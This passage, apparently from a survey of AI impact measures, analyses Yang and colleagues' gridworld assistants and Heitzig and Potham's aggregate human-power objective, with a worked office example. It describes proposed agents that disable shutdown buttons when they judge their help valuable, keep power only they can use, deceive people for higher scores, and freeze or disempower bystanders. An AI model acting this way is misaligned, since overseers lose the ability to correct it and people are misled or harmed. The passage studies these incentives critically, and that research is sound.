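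The choice of layouts also affects the rates. The generator started the user in a place with few exits and put boxes beside the user, but left the bystander a route to its first goal, so the user needed help and the bystander had something to lose. The percentages are evidence that the problem can arise in many small-board layouts, but they don't estimate how often it happens in offices or homes.

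### The power to freeze someone

The assistants in the last row could stop the bystander from moving for three steps at a time. Adding this ability raised the rate from 58% to 96% for the goal-inferring assistant. In the layout the researchers examined, the assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user.

In Yang and colleagues' explanation, the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference with the user's progress. If the bystander might step into the user's path, freezing the bystander makes the path more predictable. The assistant isn't penalized for the bystander's loss of influence, so it has no reason to avoid causing it.

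For the empowering assistant, the rate was 27% with the ability to freeze and 31% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how they calculated the user's empowerment. The calculation simulates many possible futures in which the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for those movements. They think this removes the assistant's incentive to suppress the bystander's movements.

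This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a bystander who moves at random can still block the user, and freezing it could sometimes help. Yang and colleagues presented the explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it by changing how the calculation represents the bystander. The reference assistant may also have affected the result. If it chose uniformly among all its actions, it would sometimes have frozen the bystander too, making the trained assistants look less harmful by comparison. The 96% rate would then be more striking, and the 27% rate would be weaker evidence that the empowering assistant was safe.

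The empowering assistant's reward contained only the user's empowerment, so its restraint did not come from concern for the bystander. It still disempowered the bystander in more than a quarter of the layouts. A different estimate of the user's empowerment, perhaps with a more accurate model of the bystander, might give it a reason to freeze people.

### What the estimate leaves out

The experiments measure something narrower than Yang and colleagues' formal definition, which uses a sequence of three actions and the policies that people actually follow. Their program varies only the first action, gives each possible action equal weight, and has everyone move at random for the remaining two steps. It then records where on the grid the person ends up.

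The estimate can therefore understate a person's influence. Someone who could reach a distant square with three well-chosen moves will rarely get there if the last two moves are random. The estimate also ignores changes that don't affect a person's position within three steps. If these people had to open files or hire staff, the estimate would miss most of what an assistant could do to them.

The user and bystander in these experiments also follow fixed rules. A real colleague who kept finding the meeting rooms full might book earlier, complain to the manager or get an assistant of their own, and any of these could reduce the loss or move it to someone else. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real settings may also involve incomplete information and longer-term effects. Extending the measure to such settings would require better approximations of empowerment.

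### Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the assistant's reward. Yang and colleagues tested this by training an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment:

J_U(π) + J_B(π)

In a separate set of 110 layouts, people had to collect a key before they could receive a reward for reaching a goal. The assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts, far more often than in the main experiment.

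Compared with the user-only assistant, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander earned significantly more reward and the user earned significantly less. In one layout that the paper describes in detail, the joint objective also reduced the user's empowerment, although both people still did better than with a random assistant.

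The user's loss is not necessarily a fault. If the user's earlier advantage came from blocking someone else, a fairer assistant would be expected to take some of it away. But an operator who pays for the assistant may not accept the loss, and the experiment does not show what a fair division would be. It gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues say there is no objectively correct way to decide whom to prioritise.

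Like an average of people's returns, a sum can reward the assistant for moving power from the bystander to the user if the user gains more than the bystander loses. Adding bystanders also creates a practical problem, because the assistant needs to know what actions each of them can take. An office assistant might know that about its operator's team, but it would know much less about visitors or people in another company.

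## Combining many people's power in one objective

The objective that Yang and colleagues tested, the sum of two people's empowerment, allows any loss to one person if the other gains enough. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective that limits such exchanges. Their agent tries to raise a single number that represents the long-term power of everyone it affects and gives the most weight to the least powerful people. It has no task of its own and doesn't try to learn what anyone wants. Their revised version, published in August 2026, derives most of the formula from axioms, conditions they think such a measure should meet.

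### From one goal to one person's power

The calculation begins with one person and one goal. A goal is a set of states that the person might want the world to be in. The person's capability for goal g is 1 if the present state s already meets the goal, and 0 if everything has ended in a state that doesn't. Otherwise it is:

C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)]

As before, s′ is the next state, E is the expected value and γ is the discount factor. Applying this rule at each step gives the probability that the person will attain the goal, discounted for any delay. With γ at 0.9, someone who is certain to reach a window in three steps has a capability of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

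Relative reachability would give the same number here. But Heitzig and Potham use the person's likely behavior instead of the best possible policy, as Turner does in defining non-obstruction. Someone who can't move the trolley in the doorway, or doesn't know which door to try, therefore has less capability.

The axioms determine only part of this formula. One axiom, an independence condition from expected utility theory, implies that capability must be some transformation of an expected value. Heitzig and Potham could not justify a particular transformation from first principles, so they chose the simplest one that worked.

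The next formula combines a person's capabilities for all possible goals into that person's power, measured in bits:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The visitor in the hall with four doors has 2 bits, if the four rooms are her only possible goals and delay doesn't matter. In the confusing corridor, which takes her to the right room 70% of the time, her capability for each room is 0.7. With ζ = 2, her power is log₂(4 × 0.7²), or about 0.97 bits.

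Each part of the formula follows from a condition. The formula uses a sum because all goals count equally, and because goals that are equally attainable in two situations should not affect how the two compare. It uses an exponent because delaying everything equally should not change which situation is better. The logarithm allows power in unrelated matters to be added. For example, a choice of four rooms is worth 2 bits and a choice of two drinks is worth 1 bit. Together they offer eight combinations, which are worth 3 bits.

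A further axiom requires ζ to be above 1, which gives more weight to goals a person can attain reliably. For example, one person might choose between two certain outcomes, while another chooses between two coin tosses with four possible outcomes in total, and can get any one of them with probability 1/2. With ζ at 1, both choices are worth 1 bit. With ζ at 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, the certain choice is still worth 1 bit but the coin tosses are worth nothing. The axiom also means that an agent would rather make someone very good at attaining a few goals than moderately good at attaining many.

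Capabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so this measure avoids having to combine rewards on different scales. But how one person's power compares with another's now depends partly on the choice of goals. If the designer divides Ana's possible goals more finely than Ben's, Ana will have more bits of power even if the two can do the same things.

### Everyone counts alike, and the least powerful count most

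To combine the power of everyone in the group, Heitzig and Potham use:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ × I_h(s))

Each person h adds a term to the sum that is large if they have little power and close to zero if they have a lot. Someone who can choose reliably among k options adds 1/k^ξ. Because of the minus sign, a smaller sum gives a higher P.

An anonymity axiom requires everyone to count equally, so the operator gets no extra weight. Another axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person to the group leave P unchanged, which keeps the measure focused on people who lack power. Either of two other conditions determines the shape of the curve. The first is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as the stronger person still has at least as much power as the weaker one afterwards. The second is that some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally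 powerful person can offset them.

This objective can favor taking many options away from an operator. Suppose the manager has eight options, Ana has two, and the inequality parameter ξ is 1. Their contributions sum to 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625, and a lower sum means the group has more power. If the agent takes four options from the manager and gives Ana one more, the sum falls to 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.583, so the group's power rises even though the two now have seven options between them instead of ten.

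Raising ξ makes it harder for a stronger person's gain to outweigh a weaker person's loss. Suppose the agent takes away one of Ana's 20 options and gives new options to either Ben, who also has 20, or the manager, who has 40. The table shows how many new options Ben or the manager would need for the group's overall power to rise. The figures for ξ = 1 match an example in the 2025 version.

| ξ | New options needed if Ben gets them | New options needed if the manager gets them |
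|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 2 | No number is enough |

As ξ grows, the least powerful person's contribution dominates the sum, so the measure comes close to scoring a group by its worst-off member. One of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' formulas does score a group by its worst-off member.

### A person's last bit of choice

Heitzig and Potham prove a corollary about taking away a person's last choice between two things. Suppose this person and k others each have 1 bit of power. The agent can't make up for reducing the first person to zero by giving the others more power, however much they gain, if:

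k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ at 1, this prevents one other person's gains from outweighing the first person's loss of choice. At the start, each of the two people contributes 1/2, so the sum is 1. If the agent removes the first person's choice, that person's contribution rises to 1. The other person's contribution can become tiny but never reaches zero, so the sum exceeds 1 and the group's power falls.

The protection fails with two others, because the sum starts at 1.5 and the agent can bring it lower by giving each of them more than four options. Protecting someone against the gains of seven others requires a ξ of 3, and protecting them against the gains of a million requires about 20. A ξ of 33 would protect against the gains of more people than are alive today, but the agent would then give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful.

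The 2025 version sets ξ at 1 to secure this protection against one other person, but the 2026 version requires only that ξ be above zero. When ξ is below 1, a large enough gain to a single other person can make up for the loss, so the axioms alone don't guarantee even the minimal protection.

Heitzig and Potham relate the corollary to minimal individual rights, and they accept that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme. But the corollary doesn't work like a right that belongs to a particular person. Suppose Ana has 1 bit and Ben has none. If the agent takes Ana's bit and gives Ben slightly more than 1 bit, the group's power rises at every value of ξ. Everyone counts alike, so under the formula this is the old distribution with a small improvement, even though Ana has lost the choice she had.

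### Power over time and the choice of action

The group's power can change from one moment to the next, and the agent can't be sure how it will change. The long-term measure covers both:

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ_t γ_r^t × 2^(−η × P(s_t)))^ρ]

The sum runs over future time steps, and γ_r sets how much less a later step counts. Heitzig and Potham's axioms leave three ways to combine power over time: adding it up, favouring extremes, or favouring an even supply. They chose the third, with η above zero. For example, if η is 1 and delay doesn't matter, 2 bits of group power now and 2 later are better than 1 now and 3 later. The axioms leave the same three options for uncertainty, and a value of ρ above zero gives the agent a reason to reduce uncertainty.

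An impatience axiom requires γ_r to be below 1. With γ_r at 0.99, a moment 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the present one. The formula therefore weights people who live at the same time equally, but gives less weight to those who live later.

The agent then scores each action a by the long-term power it expects to follow:

Q(s, a) = −log₂ E[2^(−L(s′))]

The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(β × Q(s, a)). With β at 5, an action that scores one bit higher than another is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham don't let the agent always take the highest-scoring action, because its world model may be wrong and the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. An agent that maximized the measure might seriously damage whatever the measure left out.

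Because of this softness, the agent will sometimes choose a bad action even when it has identified a better one. Heitzig and Potham consider an agent that holds a switch that would destroy the world. With any finite β, the agent has some chance of pressing it. They suggest that the agent could plan as if it will make frequent mistakes, then use a higher β when it acts.

### Menus, confirmation and commitments

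Empowerment rises with every option that leads to a different outcome, so an agent that maximised it would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's agent has a reason to stop adding options, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from.

Suppose each option leads to a different goal, and the person is about 20 times as likely to choose the right option as any particular wrong one. With ζ at 2, the person's power is 1.80 bits with five options, 2.40 bits with 19 and only 1.51 bits with 100. The agent therefore offers about 19. In general, the best number is:

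k = (e^β_h − 1) / (ζ − 1)

Here β_h, which describes how reliably the person chooses, is 3. A person with 19 options picks the right one only 53% of the time, which makes the result less reassuring than it looks. Adding options makes more goals attainable, and with ζ at 2 this outweighs the errors until the person is wrong nearly half the time. With ζ at 4, the agent would offer six options and the person would choose correctly about 80% of the time.

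People's mistakes also give the agent a reason to ask for confirmation. In one example, a person wants the agent to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If a later answer contradicts the first, the exchange starts again. With the person's discount factor at 0.99, capability is 0.89 if the agent obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the agent asks once. In the 2025 version, the agent asked twice because the calculation left out part of the delay.

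This example assumes the agent cares only about the person's present power. An agent that also values later power has another reason to delay an irreversible action, because the person can still choose until the agent acts. Heitzig and Potham expect the agent to obey eventually, since a choice the agent never carries out gives the person no power.

Commitments matter because people can use an assistant better if they know how it will respond. The 2025 version describes two buttons and an agent that can do either A or B. If the agent says which button does what, and the person presses the right one 90% of the time, the sum inside the logarithm is 2 × 0.81 = 1.62. If the agent does A without asking, the sum is 1. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled and secretly plans how to respond, the person has to guess and the sum is 0.5. Unlabelled buttons are therefore worse for the person than no choice.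 Labels don't affect empowerment, as the swapped door signs showed, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to explain the buttons.

These differences all come from including people's errors and beliefs in the calculation. Heitzig and Potham prove them only for small models, usually with one person, so the proofs show what the objective gives an agent an incentive to do, not how a complex system would act.

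### Refusing to be switched off

Heitzig and Potham also write that their agent will often prevent its own destruction, which people may not want. If the agent expects to keep helping someone, its destruction would permanently reduce that person's power, whereas a pause would reduce it only temporarily.

In the 2025 version's example, a person can effectively attain 100 goals with the agent's help. The agent can disable a pause button and a destroy button, and it expects the person to have a 1% chance per step of pressing each one. In most cases, the agent leaves only the pause button working, but it disables both if the person could attain only about one goal without the agent. If the chance of pressing the destroy button falls to 0.1%, the agent leaves both working if the person could attain at least 92 goals alone.

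The agent thus allows people to destroy it mainly when it expects that they won't. It is also more likely to disable the pause button when it believes its help is more valuable. That belief comes from its world model, so an agent that overestimated its usefulness would resist the people most able to notice the mistake. It would then fail Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience, which requires an AI to shut down whenever the person requests it.

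The same concern for future power can make the agent paternalistic. In another example, a person who can attain 100 goals asks for a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill gives the person one more option, but taking it removes almost all the others. With γ_r at 0.99, the agent gives the person the pill only if the chance that they will take it is below about one in a million per step.

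### The agent's own power

An agent with this objective may become more powerful than the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham imagine a series of boxes full of switches. Each switch controls a different part of the world, but fewer than half the switches in each box have labels people can read. The agent opens a box, gives people the readable switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches they can't use would delay opening the next box. If the next box opens only after someone has used the remaining switches, the agent uses them. An AI research assistant could gain power in the same way if it made discoveries that only it could understand.

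AUP would penalise the agent for opening the boxes, since every switch lets it do more. Heitzig and Potham's formulas contain no term for the agent's power, so they don't limit it. In a project summary for AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, Heitzig wrote that the design discourages an agent from seeking power that would disempower humans. The design does not discourage the agent from gaining power at nobody's immediate expense. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether such gains are a problem if human power also rises.

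One concern is that people's measured power may depend on the agent's continued good behavior, because the formula for capability uses the agent's own expected policy. Someone who can get any of 100 things by asking the agent has almost as many bits of measured power as someone who can do all 100 alone, even though the agent might later refuse. The measure would not reflect this vulnerability unless the agent predicted its own refusal.

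As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest having the agent assume a small chance at every step that it will break down or begin to minimise human power. This should discourage the agent from making people dependent on it. It might also give the agent a reason to hold less power, since a corrupted version of itself could use that power. They describe this idea in an appendix and don't work out how it would change the agent's behaviour.

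### Moving power between people

The agent will usually divide resources equally between two people, but it may not if resources are worth much more when one person has them all. Suppose half a laboratory's equipment gives a researcher 0.25 bits of power, and all of it gives 1 bit. With ξ at 1, the two researchers' contributions sum to 1.68 if the equipment is divided equally and 1.5 if one of them gets everything. The agent prefers the lower sum, so it gives everything to one researcher. With ξ at 4, it would divide the equipment equally. The level of inequality aversion that the 2025 version adopts therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

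The formula also takes no account of how people came to have their power or whether they are entitled to it. An operator might refuse to use an assistant that kept transferring the operator's options to other people. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise, in which the agent helps its operator but takes only actions that are not expected to reduce long-term aggregate power. An action is allowed if:

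E[2^(−L(s′))] ≤ 2^(−η × P(s)) / (1 − γ_r)

The right-hand side is what the left-hand side would be if the group's present power lasted forever. This makes the objective much more like an ordinary impact measure, with the group's present power as the baseline. As with other baselines of this kind, no action might be allowed if, for example, an epidemic were about to reduce everyone's power whatever the agent did. The rule also protects only the aggregate, so the agent could still help its operator at one person's expense if a third person gained enough.

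### Encouraging false beliefs

The agent may also mislead people about each other if the resulting mistakes would give those people more power. In an example from the 2025 version, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 probability of attaining their goal. If only one cooperates, that person's probability is 1/3 and the other's is 1. If neither cooperates, each has a probability of 1/6.

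Each of the two people does better by refusing if they expect the other to cooperate, and by cooperating if they expect the other to refuse. If both have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other takes advantage. But if the agent convinces each that the other will refuse, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this lowers their contributions to the sum from 10 to about 3.6, so the agent has a strong reason to deceive them.

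Heitzig and Potham propose an extra penalty on the difference between what people believe others will do and what the agent expects those others to do. This penalty would discourage this particular deception, but it isn't part of the main objective.

They don't regard all the behavior described here as a fault. The agent resists shutdown, gains power, redistributes it or misleads people only when this raises aggregate human power, so they say "it is not clear whether they should be considered undesirable or not". This defence depends on how good the measure is, and Heitzig and Potham argue that the agent should not maximise it fully because it will almost certainly miss things that matter. A person's ability to trust what an assistant says is a plausible example. The agent would count a loss of trust only if its world model predicted that the lie would later stop people from attaining their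 goals.

### What the agent has to know

Errors in the agent's model of human behavior affect what it does. If the agent believes that β_h is 1 when it is really 3, it will offer the person two options instead of 19. Even for the group as a whole, the 2025 version's claim that the agent would not disempower humans "by definition" holds only as far as the agent's world model is accurate. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but false model, and that the agent could then engage in "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

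The behavior model also affects how the agent treats power over other people. When the agent calculates what the team can achieve, it averages over the goals that the manager might have, so if the manager gains the right to cancel anyone's booking, the agent can't just assume that the manager will never use it. This is better than predicting the manager's behavior from one assumed goal, but the result still depends on which goals are included and how the manager is modeled as pursuing them. Heitzig and Potham leave the study of one person's ability to change another's power to later work.

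The choice of goals can distort the measure in other ways. They suggest that a designer could avoid choosing by making every possible state a goal. But then the board of useless switches from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' objection to empowerment would count here too, because every pattern of switches would be a goal. A designer who leaves the patterns out has to judge that nobody cares about them.

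The designer also has to decide whom to include in the sum. Heitzig's summary for AI Safety Camp mentions that the measure could cover sentient beings in general. Anyone left out has no weight, so the agent could take away their last choice to give someone included a small gain. Including more people creates a different problem, because each person adds a positive amount to the sum and a larger sum means less measured power. A new person with any realistic level of power therefore lowers the group's score. The agent would have a reason to prevent births if the sum grew with the population, and it could raise the score by letting the least powerful die if people were dropped from the sum at death. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind when the method covers very large populations, and they note that theories of welfare also face them.

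### One test with one person

The 2025 version reports a single experiment, in a gridworld with a robot and one simulated human. A locked door, which only the robot could open, stood between the human and a green square. The robot did not know that the green square was the human's goal, and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

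This shows that an agent can learn a useful sequence of actions from the measure of individual power. It provides no evidence about the choices on distribution, because only one person was involved. That person also couldn't switch the robot off, and the robot had no opportunity to deceive anyone.

The 2026 version contains no experiments. Heitzig and Potham plan another paper on estimating the measure in worlds too large for exact calculation. They call for tests with real people in large settings where safety matters, and for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

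## Six shifts of power scored by each measure

Researchers have tested impact measures in different simulated worlds, with different tasks and parties, so their results are hard to compare. A small constructed example allows a direct comparison. Its numbers don't describe a real system and are round to keep the arithmetic short.

An agent, its operator and a bystander share an office. Each of them could bring about any one of four changes to the office with a probability of 0.5. Leaving the office as it is counts as a fifth goal, which is already attained. If the agent did nothing, these abilities would stay the same, so the choice of baseline makes no difference. The agent then causes one of six shifts:

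1. **The agent gains and nobody loses.** It copies a master key but doesn't use it against anyone. Its ability rises to 1 for each of the four goals.
2. **The agent gains at people's cost.** It uses the key to take over rooms. Its ability rises to 1, and the operator's and bystander's fall to 0.25.
3. **The operator gains at the bystander's cost.** The agent gives the operator first claim on every room. The operator's ability rises to 1 and the bystander's falls to 0.25.
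4. **The operator gains and nobody loses.** The agent teaches the operator a useful skill, which raises the operator's ability to 1.
5. **Everyone loses.** The agent wipes a drive that all three rely on, and every ability falls to 0.25.
6. **Another system crowds people out.** The agent starts a booking program that gives way to the agent but not to people. The agent stays at 0.5, and the two people fall to 0.25.

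### The arithmetic

The agent's ability is the best it could do, as in AUP, while the people's abilities depend on how everyone is likely to behave. Each party's four abilities change by the same amount, so its mean change equals its change for any one goal. If the agent's ability rises from 0.5 to 1, its mean change is 0.5. Measures that count only gains, or both gains and losses, score this as 0.5, while a measure that counts only losses scores it as zero. For the people, the table shows the operator's loss and then the sum of both people's losses.

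The remaining scores use Heitzig and Potham's measure of power with ζ at 2 and no discounting. If a person has ability C for each of the four goals, their power in bits is:

log₂(1 + 4 × C²)

The 1 comes from the goal already attained. Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy at least one of a person's possible goals, which keeps individual power from falling below zero. An ability of 0.25 gives log₂ 1.25 = 0.32 bits, 0.5 gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and 1 gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.

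For the aggregate P, each person contributes 1 divided by the number inside that logarithm, raised to the power ξ. With ξ at 1, the contributions for abilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. With ξ at 2, they are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04. P is minus the base-2 logarithm of the sum of everyone's contributions. It starts at −log₂(0.5 + 0.5) = 0 with ξ at 1 and at −log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = 1 with ξ at 2.

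In the table, higher numbers mean a larger penalty in the five columns for changes and losses, but more human power in the last three.

| Shift | Agent, operator, bystander | Agent's change, both directions | Agent's gains | Agent's losses | Operator's loss | Both people's losses | People's summed bits | P, ξ = 1 | P, ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
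| 1. Agent gains, nobody loses | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Agent gains at people's cost | 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.64 | −0.68 | −0.36 |
| 3. Operator gains at bystander's cost | 0.5, 1, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.64 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 4. Operator gains, nobody loses | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.32 | 0.51 | 1.79 |
| 5. Everyone loses | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.64 | −0.68 | −0.36 |
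| 6. Another system crowds people out | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.64 | −0.68 | −0.36 |

### When the agent gains

The measures of the agent's gains give the same score whether the agent keeps the master key in a drawer or uses it to take over the building. With Turner and colleagues' scaling and default weight, AUP would subtract 0.67 from the task reward in both cases. The measures of people's abilities score the two cases differently, but they do not penalize copying the key.

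Whether copying the key deserves a penalty depends on how likely a harmless gain is to become harmful. Stavrianos's constant-sum result gives one reason for concern. The three abilities add up to 1.5 at the start. If that total were fixed, an agent that raised its own ability to 1 would leave 0.5 for the two people, or 0.25 each if they shared the loss equally, as in the second shift. If all three wanted the same things, the agent's gain need not reduce the people's abilities, which is the common-payoff case in *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*.

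The gain and the loss can also come at different times. The agent's ability rises to 1 when it copies the key, but people lose their ability later, when the agent starts using the key for goals that conflict with theirs. A penalty on the agent's gains applies at the time of copying, but a penalty on people's losses applies then only if the agent's model predicts how it will use the key.

Heitzig and Potham mention that one can use P to reason about the balance of power between humanity and AI. By the same formula, the agent's power rises from 1 bit to 2.32 bits when it copies the key, while each person still has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham's objective does not include this change.

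### When the operator gains at the bystander's cost

Giving the operator first claim on the rooms scores zero on every measure of the agent's abilities and on the measure of the operator's loss. An agent with any of these penalties would make this change for the smallest task reward. The bystander's loss appears only in measures that include the bystander, and some of those don't count it as bad.

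The people's summed bits rise from 2 to 2.64, because the operator gains 1.32 bits and the bystander loses only 0.68. Even if the bystander lost all ability to bring about the four changes, the sum would be 2.32, still above the initial 2. The transfer raises the sum unless the bystander's bits are given at least about 1.95 times the weight of the operator's.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests a different kind of weighting, which gives more weight to whoever has the lower expected return, so nobody has to decide in advance who deserves it. If the worse-off person's ability counts twice and the better-off person's once, the total is 1.5 before the transfer (2 × 0.5 + 0.5) and 1.5 after it (2 × 0.25 + 1). The transfer lowers the score only if the worse-off person counts more than twice as much.

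With ξ at 1, P does not change either, since the contributions go from 0.5 + 0.5 to 0.2 + 0.8. The Pigou–Dalton condition, which makes P averse to inequality, doesn't apply here. It covers only transfers in which one person gains exactly as many bits as the other loses, and the operator gains almost twice as many as the bystander loses. The transfer raises P if ξ is below 1 and lowers it if ξ is above 1. With ξ at 2, the bystander's contribution alone (0.64) is larger than the starting total of 0.5, so no gain to the operator could make up for the bystander's loss.

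The exact tie also depends on two other choices, one of which is ζ, the weight on reliability. Heitzig and Potham prefer a value of 2 partly for its symmetry. Someone who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and if chance selects one of the k outcomes whatever the person does, a ζ of 2 gives them −log₂ k bits. This convention is reasonable, but it has little bearing on how to treat a bystander. With ξ still at 1, the transfer lowers P from 0.27 to 0.21 if ζ is 1.5, and raises it from −0.42 to −0.19 if ζ is 3. Heitzig and Potham used the values that produce the tie, ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, in their one-person gridworld test.

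The other choice is whether to count the goal that is already attained. Without it, the operator would gain 2 bits and the bystander would lose 2, so the summed bits would not change. With ξ at 1, P would fall from −1 to −2.09. Counting the attained goal therefore makes the bystander's loss look smaller, because the bystander keeps that goal whatever else happens.

The result also depends on how many people gain. Suppose a colleague of the operator also rises from 0.5 to 1, while the bystander falls to 0.25 as before. With ξ at 2, the contributions fall from 0.75 to 0.72, so P rises and the transfer is permitted, although the same inequality aversion ruled it out when only one person gained.

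How long the advantage lasts may matter too. If the operator has first claim on the rooms one day and the bystander has it the next, P is 0.56 on both days with ξ at 2, the same as if the operator had first claim on both. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that combines each person's power over time before it combines people. With equal weight on both days, no extra aversion to changes over time (η = 1) and ξ at 2, the sum of contributions is 2 if nothing changes, 2 if the two people take turns and 2.72 if the operator always goes first. A lower sum is better, so this version penalises a lasting advantage but not taking turns. They chose to combine people first mainly for practical reasons.

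### When one person gains and nobody loses

None of the measures gives a worse score when the agent teaches the operator a skill. Heitzig and Potham require P to rise whenever one person's power rises and nobody else's falls, so P rises here for every value of ξ. The weighted total with double weight on the worse-off person also rises, from 1.5 to 2. Inequality aversion in these formulas affects how gains and losses offset each other, but it does not penalise a gap that opens because one person gains.

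People usually want this, since most useful assistance makes one person more capable. But the operator now has twice the bystander's ability and could later use it against the bystander. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent's aversion to inequality to make it especially reluctant to give someone the means to harm others. In the example, this depends on the probability the agent assigns to such harm.

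Suppose the agent assigns probability q to the operator using the new skill to reduce the bystander's ability to 0.25. The bystander's expected ability is then 0.5 − 0.25q. With ξ at 2, P falls below its starting value only if q is above about 62%. With ξ at 1, P never falls below its starting value, because even certain harm only returns it to that value. A rule that let nobody lose more than 2% of their ability, the margin Turner suggested for non-obstruction, would forbid giving the operator the skill once q was above 4%. The formula therefore determines how likely an agent can consider misuse and still be allowed to give someone a dangerous ability.

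### Destroyed options and a second system

Wiping the shared drive is the only harmful shift where the agent's losses are a good guide to people's, because all three parties lose the same abilities. AUP still penalizes it less than copying the key, because the agent's ability changes by 0.25 instead of 0.5. An agent would therefore need half as much task reward to destroy half of everyone's abilities as it would to acquire a key it never used.

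An objective that rewarded the agent for becoming weaker would do worse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested that an agent could avoid side effects by minimising its own empowerment. Turner and colleagues objected that the result depends too much on how the designer describes the agent's actions. If the measure of power in the example stands in for empowerment, there is another problem. Wiping the drive reduces the agent's power from 1 bit to 0.32, so an agent that minimised its own power would have a reason to wipe it.

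The two people end up with the same abilities whether the agent takes over the rooms, wipes the drive or starts the booking program, so the measures based on people's abilities give all three shifts the same score. This is appropriate if only what people have lost matters. It is less helpful to someone who wants to reverse the loss, since an agent that has taken the rooms could give them back, while the data on a wiped drive may be lost for good. A measure that covered a longer period could reflect that difference, but the abilities in the table describe only the moment after the shift.

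For the booking program, even the measures based on people depend on a prediction. If the agent's model treats the new program as an inert file, it predicts that both people will stay at 0.5, and every column stays the same as at the start. If the model gives the program a 4% chance of crowding people out, their expected ability falls to 0.49, a loss of exactly 2%. A limit that tolerates losses of 2% would let the agent start the program. The agent would need a fairly accurate model of a system it may never have seen running.

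### Combining a cap with limits on losses

Since measures of the agent's gains and measures of people's losses miss different shifts, a designer could use both. A company might start with a cap of, say, 0.1 on how much the agent's own ability can rise, and a rule that its customer must not lose any ability. The cap would prevent the agent from copying the key, with or without a takeover. The rule would prevent it from wiping the drive and, if it predicted the effect, from starting the booking program. Of the five shifts that involve a loss to somebody or a gain in the agent's power, only the transfer from the bystander to the customer would still be allowed.

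Extending the rule to everyone closes that gap. If neither person may lose more than 2% of their ability, the combination permits only the fourth shift, in which the operator learns a skill. The operator need not lose anything under this rule. An assistant that can raise the operator's ability to 1 either by teaching or by taking rooms from the bystander would have to teach. Yang and colleagues report that their assistants chose to help the user in ways that harmed the bystander even when they could have helped both.

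The cap should probably apply only to gains. AUP also penalises the agent's losses, partly because they can stand in for other people's. If the designer measures people's losses directly, that substitute is unnecessary and can do harm. For example, if the agent returned a key it no longer needed and its own ability fell to 0.25, AUP would penalise it as much as for wiping the drive.

But this combination would also forbid things that people want, such as some research. Suppose an agent develops a technique that raises its own ability to 1 and both people's to 0.75. Everyone is better off, and P rises from 0 to 0.70 with ξ at 1, but the agent's gain of 0.5 is far above the cap. The cap would have to be at least 0.5 to permit this research, and that would also let the agent copy the master key.

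Another is undoing an injustice. If the operator already has first claim on the rooms, a fair booking system would lower the operator's ability from 1 to 0.5 and raise the bystander's from 0.25 to 0.5. The limit on losses forbids this, and so does non-obstruction when it protects everyone.

An action that lowered the operator's ability from 0.5 to 0.48 and raised the bystander's to 0.9 would break the 2% limit, though many operators might accept it. A looser limit would permit the action, but repeated losses would then compound faster than they do with the 2% margin for non-obstruction. Measuring every loss from a fixed starting point would prevent this compounding, but the agent might then have to make up for losses it did not cause.

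### Limiting the aggregate instead

A designer could keep the cap on the agent's gains and replace the individual limits with a rule that P must not fall. With ξ at 2, this rule gives the same results as the individual limits for all six shifts. It also permits the fair booking system, which raises P from 0.56 to 1. However, it protects the bystander less than the individual limits do. If the operator's ability rises to 1, the bystander's can fall from 0.5 to 0.35 and P will still rise slightly, to 1.03.

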